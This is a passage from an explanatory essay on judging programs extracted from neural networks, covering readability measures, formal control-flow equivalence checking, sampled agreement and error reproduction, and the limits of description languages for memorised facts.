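A program's line count does not show how much a reader has to understand. A `project` line for 26 letters has a matrix of 676 numbers. The reader can ignore them if the matrix is `inp==out` but may need all 676 if it is arbitrary, and the line count is one in both cases. One of the programs for copying lists has a variable with an entry for every possible triple of tokens, which would be 17,576 entries for 26 letters. The most extreme program, `prediction = network(input)`, has one line and perfect match accuracy.

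A fairer measure would include the size of every table and function that the program uses. It still would not measure readability, because a compressed file is short but unreadable. A reader needs to be able to answer a question about the program by reading only a small part of it. One way to measure this is to count the lines and table entries someone has to look up to predict the output for a given input.

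The most direct way to compare the languages is to ask people, as Yakdan and the developers of dewolf did with decompiled code. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this with programs extracted from networks. Such an experiment could give one group the program and another group only examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Both groups would then predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, and how it behaves after a change to one internal value. Without the second group, a good result might only show that people had guessed the task. For example, someone who knows that the task is to find the most frequent letter can predict nearly every answer without seeing the program.

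### Exact checks and sampled agreement

For structured code, software can sometimes prove that two versions are equivalent. *CF-GKAT* (Zhang, Kappé and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing the control flow of programs with loops, gotos, `break` and `return`. The method treats each action and test as an unknown, and accepts two programs as equivalent exactly when they carry out the same actions in the same order, whatever the tests return along the way. For a fixed number of tests, its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the programs.

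The checker would accept the goto version of `test2`, from the section on decompilers, as equivalent to the version with a copied block. It would reject the version that tests a1 again after block 3, because it can't establish that "print 3" doesn't change a1. It can handle variables that only receive fixed values, like `exit` in `test3`, because their meaning is simple enough to track.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a number-factoring function from the coreutils. They replaced its actions and tests with numbered placeholders, compiled it and decompiled it with Ghidra. The result had three more gotos than the original, and the checker confirmed within a fraction of a second that the two were equivalent. They first had to clean up Ghidra's output by hand, and their software could prepare only 807 of the 1,425 functions in the coreutils.

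*CF-GKAT* (Van Koevering, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a complete set of laws for proving such equivalences in general, instead of for one pair of programs at a time. The researchers checked their proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. One of their examples is a common way of compiling conditions like `(a && b) || c`. They took it from another paper and point out that it had connected some of the branches wrongly.

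This kind of check would reveal almost nothing about a transformer. A forward pass contains no tests, so the checker could only confirm that two passes carry out the same actions in the same order. Everything of interest is inside those actions, which the method treats as unknown to stay fast and complete.

The proof that D-RASP's full translation is exact doesn't cover the pruned program, so the evidence that the pruned program matches the model comes from samples. If a program and a model agree on 1,000 random inputs, they could still disagree on up to 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way (at 95% confidence). The sample gives no limit for other kinds of input. The model with the weight of 0.98 would pass any number of tests on strings of up to 98 letters.

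Overall agreement can also hide a failure to reproduce the model's errors. If a model is right on 90% of inputs, an explanation that matches all of its correct answers and none of its errors would still have a match accuracy of 0.9. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately for a model's correct and incorrect answers, using circuits for several standard tasks. Many of the circuits closely reproduced the correct answers but missed most of the errors. A circuit that finds the right answer by a different method would give this result. They consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Programs extracted from networks should have to pass the same test wherever the model makes enough errors.

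### Would a better language be enough?

There is good evidence that the right language can make a network much easier to read. Modular addition is very hard to recognize from a network's weights, and describing it with carries would be wrong, but its description is short once the language includes angles and rotations. A run of 1,000 a's also has a short description once the language includes counting. Anyone faced with an unreadable program can therefore always hope that the language is missing an operation. The failures of existing methods don't refute this. At least some of MIPS's 30 failures probably reflect its limited search, since the networks were small and the tasks had been chosen by hand.

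No language can make every program short. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers. There are 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so almost all of them need about 23,000 bits to describe exactly. A new language could have a one-word command for this list, but then the command's definition would have to contain the list. Language models learn many facts that don't follow from one another, so a complete program for such a model would have to be long.

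A long description can still be readable if each question requires only a small part of it, as when someone looks up one entry in a telephone directory. A computation would be harder to understand if almost every answer depended on most of a long description. The results on parameter decomposition give some hope that language models are not generally like this, but caution is warranted because supposedly unimportant parts could do damage in combination.

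Neither side can prove its case with the programs found so far. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and a researcher who adds a new operation for every difficult model can make any program look short. In a fairer test, researchers would fix the list of operations before looking at a new set of models and count the operations' definitions toward each program's length. If the same list kept working on models trained for other tasks, that would be evidence that the language had captured something about how networks compute.
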